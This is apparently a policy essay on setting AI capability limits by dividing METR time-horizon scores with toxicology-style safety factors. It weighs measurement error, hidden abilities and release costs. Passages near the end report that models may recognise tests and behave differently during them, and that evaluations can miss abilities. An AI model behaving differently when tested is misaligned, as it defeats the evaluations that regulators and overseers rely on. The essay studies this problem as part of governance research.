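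Suppose that a good trial finds no meaningful uplift from a model with an eight-hour horizon. The regulator divides by 2 in case the testers failed to bring out some of the model's abilities, and by another 2 for progress before the next test:

8 ÷ (2 × 2) = 2 hours.

A model with a longer horizon would need safeguards. Adding a factor of 2 for users and another for the gap between tests and real-world use would cut the limit to 30 minutes.

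All of these factors of 2 are invented, but some data supports the one for progress. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. For tests m months apart, the factor should therefore be 2^(m/4), which is 2 for four months and about 2.8 for six.

A model within the limit could still complete eight-hour tasks. If the odds of success halve whenever the length of the task doubles, a model with a two-hour horizon has odds of 1 to 4 on an eight-hour task, so it succeeds one time in five. Five independent attempts would give a 67% chance of at least one success.

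### Does dividing a score mean anything?

Dividing a test score by a safety factor makes sense only if ratios between scores are meaningful. Suppose a model scores 80% on a multiple-choice biology test and gives no uplift in a trial. Applying two safety factors of 2 would set the limit at 20%. If each question has four options, random guessing scores 25% on average, so a model that knew no biology would exceed the limit.

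Time horizons avoid this absurdity, but the same proportional increase in time does not always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were barely harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

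With a point of departure of 30 minutes, a margin of 4 would lower the limit to 7.5 minutes but add almost no protection. The same margin would add more protection in going from eight hours to two, because difficulty rises steadily with task length over that range. A regulator could also apply the margin to difficulty itself and use Fithian's curve to convert the result back into hours.

Even a perfect measure of task difficulty would not measure danger. Toxicologists can divide doses because greater sensitivity often acts like a larger dose. For instance, someone who clears a chemical from the body at a tenth of the usual rate can end up with about ten times as much of it in their blood. Dividing AI time horizons would require a similar relationship, such as a skilled attacker getting as much help from a model with a two-hour horizon as an average attacker gets from one with an eight-hour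 horizon. Researchers could test this by giving models with different horizons to people with different levels of skill. Until they do, the division lacks the kind of justification that biology provides in toxicology.

Other measures also have defects. Effective compute has true ratios, but it is only loosely linked to harm. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A margin on loss could therefore miss much of what makes a model useful to an attacker.

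Any margin also relies on the assumption that warning signs appear before the danger does. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that this assumption has little support. The gap between a warning sign and the dangerous ability might be smaller than expected, or both might appear at once. Testing more often helps when the gap is small, but not when there is none. Anthropic's 2023 policy suggested testing after every doubling of effective compute at higher levels of risk.

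### Where would the factors come from?

Toxicologists had little evidence for their safety factor of 100 when they adopted it, but they could later compare how animals and people responded to dozens of drugs. AI evaluators have no similar record of whether models that looked safe in a study later caused a catastrophe.

The invented factor of 2 for hidden abilities may be far too low. A test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which the model GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% with one attempt at each flaw and 100% with several.

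Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model this problem mathematically. They place danger on a single scale and ask how far the highest level that the tests detect falls short of the true level. If the tests are equally sensitive all along the scale, the chance of a shortfall greater than s is

e^(−ks),

where k is the sensitivity of the tests. The average shortfall is 1/k. To be 95% sure of covering the shortfall, a margin has to be ln 20 ÷ k, or about three times the average.

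Suppose the scale counts doublings of the time horizon and tests miss one doubling on average. A factor of 2 then covers the shortfall only 63% of the time. Covering it 95% of the time takes three doublings, or a factor of 8, which lowers the limit in the example from two hours to 30 minutes. Bova and colleagues concede that the sensitivity of real tests will usually be difficult to estimate.

Choosing safety factors should get easier, because a developer that keeps its old models can retest them when someone finds a better technique. The difference between a model's first score and its best later score directly measures what the first test missed. After a few dozen models, evaluators could choose a factor that would have covered this difference for 95% of them. The same records would show how far each developer's models had advanced between tests. The other two factors would remain largely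 guesswork, except perhaps for cybercrime, where attacks are common enough to compare with test results.

Some errors in measuring time horizons would mostly cancel out if a limit were set at "a quarter of the horizon of the model in the trial" rather than at "two hours". In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But the estimated doubling time never changed by more than 10%, which suggests that such errors shift most models' horizons by a similar factor.

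### When models outrun the measure

The two-hour limit would have been out of date before 2026 began. In January, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, so the measurement uncertainty exceeded the margin of 4. Cotra explains that the test had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of timing someone.

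METR has since added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In METR's post on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. The update also shows that these abilities are uneven. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A long horizon on tasks with checkable answers may therefore overstate what a model can do in work that depends on judgement.

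A regulator could respond by repeating the trial with a current model. If the trial found no uplift, the point of departure would move up. If it found some, the need for safeguards would be clear without a margin. But suppose the trial takes eight months from recruitment to results. Horizons double twice in that time, so when the results arrive, the newest models have horizons four times as long as the tested model's, which uses up the entire margin. Unless trials become much faster, the leading models would almost always be over the limit, and the rule would in practice require safeguards on every new model until somebody had cleared it.

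### When the test becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to aim for a particular result. If a two-hour limit cost companies money, they would have a reason to keep measured horizons low without making their models any less useful to an attacker. Models can also behave differently during tests than in ordinary use. Anthropic warns in its current policy that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, and lists as a limitation of its August 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

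A bigger safety margin is a poor remedy for a distorted test, because an uncertainty factor allows for errors only up to a certain size and a distorted test can be wrong by any amount. Toxicologists have to worry about companies that hide or slant their studies, but a chemical is equally poisonous whether or not anyone is testing it, whereas an AI model may behave differently during a test.

Evaluators can reduce the distortion by using tests that the developer has not seen, combining several measures, and comparing test results with what a model does in ordinary use. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider a limit on the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that still slows progress when companies relabel their work to avoid the limit. A limit on a test score should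 likewise still reduce harm after developers have adapted to it.

### The price of a low limit

By late 2026, a model with a two-hour horizon was weak. A ban on releasing anything stronger would cut customers off from most of what they now use AI for, to prevent misuse by a few. Westover and Sheffield face a similar trade-off. They would rather restrict too much than too little, and they note that counting all of a company's work as restricted would be simple and hard to evade. But they propose a narrower rule, partly so that companies can use the rest of their computing power to improve safety.

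However, exceeding a limit need not block a release. Anthropic still released Claude Opus 4, with extra protection against catastrophic misuse and theft. The better the safeguards stop attackers without obstructing everyone else, the less harm it does to set the limit too low.

A developer could also get a higher limit by producing better evidence. If outside experts had full access to a model, trained it further and found few hidden abilities, the regulator might reduce that factor from 2 to 1.25, which would raise the limit from 2 hours to 3.2. Testing every two months instead of every four would reduce the factor for progress to 1.4 and raise the limit to about 4.5 hours. As with pesticides, companies would also have to report unfavorable results, for example by registering each trial before it starts.

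Anthropic's 2025 default created much the same incentive without any arithmetic, because the company had to pay for the stricter safeguards until it could show that a model did not need them. Its current policy reverses that burden for AI research, where the threshold counts as met if Anthropic determines that it is. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the Centre for the Governance of AI on the February 2026 rewrite, argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow in practice. That is a fair defence of changing a voluntary promise, but it is also a reason for a regulator to set the default, since a company can rewrite its own policy when the safeguards become too expensive.
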